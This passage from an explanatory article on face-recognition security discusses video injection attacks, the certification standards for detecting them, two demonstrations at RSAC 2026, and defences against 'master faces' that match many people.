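More accurate face matching doesn't stop injection. NIST's rules require providers of remote identity checks to look for virtual cameras, device emulators and phones with their built-in protections removed, and to analyse the submitted media for signs of forgery. For logins that compare faces centrally, the system must authenticate the sensor or device before it captures the face. A system can also set an unpredictable task, such as reading out a phrase or reflecting coloured lights in a random order, which a prepared video can't follow. A still image of a master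 face would fail such a task, so the attacker would have to animate it.

Testing for injection is less mature than testing for prints and masks. The FIDO Alliance requires vendors to document their protections, but the laboratory only checks this documentation and does not attack the product. In Europe, the technical specification CEN/TS 18099 provides for injection tests. In July 2026 it was the only formal specification of its kind in use, according to Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments*. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, was still in development and will probably give more weight to attacks that are harder to detect and block. A European standard for identity checks, ETSI EN 119 461, already makes injection tests mandatory.

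In the United States, the Kantara Initiative, which certifies services against NIST's guidelines, has added injection detection to its criteria (Biometric Update, *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*).

Products have begun to pass the European tests. iProov (2026) announced that its liveness product had reached the High level of CEN/TS 18099 in an evaluation by an accredited laboratory, and claims it was the first to do so. A pass is less informative than a detection rate. Cameras that cryptographically sign their images would be stronger protection, but experts from the European Association for Biometrics don't expect them to become mandatory soon.

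### What attackers use instead

Two demonstrations presented at the RSAC security conference in San Francisco in March 2026 show how an attacker can get past face recognition without a master face. In one, Jake Moore, an adviser at the security company ESET, made a false identity document with a commercial image tool and used an AI tool to inject a video past a bank's liveness check. He opened an account, closed it immediately and told the bank, according to Biometric Update's *Cybersecurity pro demonstrates IAD importance for facial recognition at RSAC 2026*. ESET's site, WeLiveSecurity, adds that the face was fictitious and that the bank has since blocked that method.

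In the other test, Moore added himself to a watchlist at a London railway station and walked through the monitored area. Software replaced his face in the camera feed with Tom Cruise's, and the system never flagged him. The software changed the video, not Moore's face, so this test is less worrying for an operator who controls the feed.

Both were single demonstrations, and neither account gives the number of failed attempts, so they don't provide a success rate. They do show that injection worked against a real bank in 2026. The fraudster in the bank test didn't need to match strangers, because the goal was to open a new account and an invented person was enough for that.

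To take over an existing account, an attacker would usually do better with a photo of the owner. NIST points out that faces aren't secrets, since anyone can find a photo online or take one. A good copy of the owner's face should nearly always match, while a master face would usually fail, and both have to get past the same liveness and injection checks. Master faces are worth using only when the attacker can try many accounts and finding a photo for each one would take more effort than hundreds of failed tries.

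Moore's tests were not crimes, and none of the master face studies from 2020 to 2026 reports an attack on a company's live accounts. But a lack of reported cases would be weak evidence that nobody has tried one, because real fraud with a master face could be hard to recognise. The system would record a face that scored above the threshold, much as it would for a genuine login or an ordinary false match.

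### Which other defences would help

A second factor is the strongest defence for logins and gates, because it works however many people a face matches. It also prevents an attacker from trying thousands of accounts, since each one requires a different phone, key or card. Account recovery needs the same protection, because if a user who has lost a phone can regain access with a selfie alone, an attacker can use a master face to do the same.

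Hiding similarity scores or adding noise to them would not protect against master faces made on another model. A company could keep its face recognition provider secret, but Paik and Hwang note that privacy rules often require companies to disclose how they handle face data, and sometimes which outside providers they use. Secrecy would therefore be hard to maintain, and it would deprive customers of useful information.

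Nguyen and colleagues recommended a better training objective, a large and balanced training collection, and a detector for fake images, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms need to be protected now against master face attacks*. Newer models trained on far more data do resist the attack much better. A fake-image detector is a less certain protection, because it may miss images from a generator it was not trained on.

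Developers could also report how their models perform against the best master faces they can find. The false match rate doesn't measure this. The FIDO Alliance warns that its own false accept rate gives no information about a dedicated attack. The security evaluation standard ISO/IEC 19989-2, which FIDO discusses, covers attacks that exploit weaknesses in the recognition algorithm, which would include master faces.

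A useful report would give the coverage of the best one, five and ten faces found, measured on people absent from both the search and the model's training, and would state how much searching was done. FIDO's usual test group of 245 people is too small for this. Five faces with 0.14 percent coverage would match about 0.3 of those people on average, so most tests would find no matches. The developer would need a large stored collection of faces instead, but could read embeddings directly from the model rather than reconstruct them from scores. As with any search for faces that match many people, the result would only be a lower limit on the coverage possible.

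Another defence is to flag faces that match too many people. A system could compare each face presented at login with, say, 10,000 reference photos of people who aren't users. At a deliberately loose false match rate of 1 in 1,000, an ordinary face would match about ten of these photos, while a typical Amazon master face would match about 27. An alarm set at 20 matches would catch more than nine in ten such master faces. If ordinary matches were random, it would also wrongly flag about one genuine user in 300.

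Real faces vary more than that, so false alarms would be more common and would mostly affect people in crowded parts of the embedding space. Refusing those users would be unfair, but asking them for a second factor would be reasonable. An attacker might try to design faces that match users but not the reference photos. The Ottawa team's experiments suggest that this is difficult when the two sets of faces are alike.

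Counting how many enrolled people a face matches would work less well at a small site. With 1,000 people enrolled and a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, only about one in seven of the Amazon master faces that opened a gate would match more than one person. A central login service could more simply look for repeated embeddings, because an attacker who reuses five faces on thousands of accounts keeps sending nearly the same five embeddings. This would require the service to keep embeddings from failed logins for a while, which creates a privacy risk.
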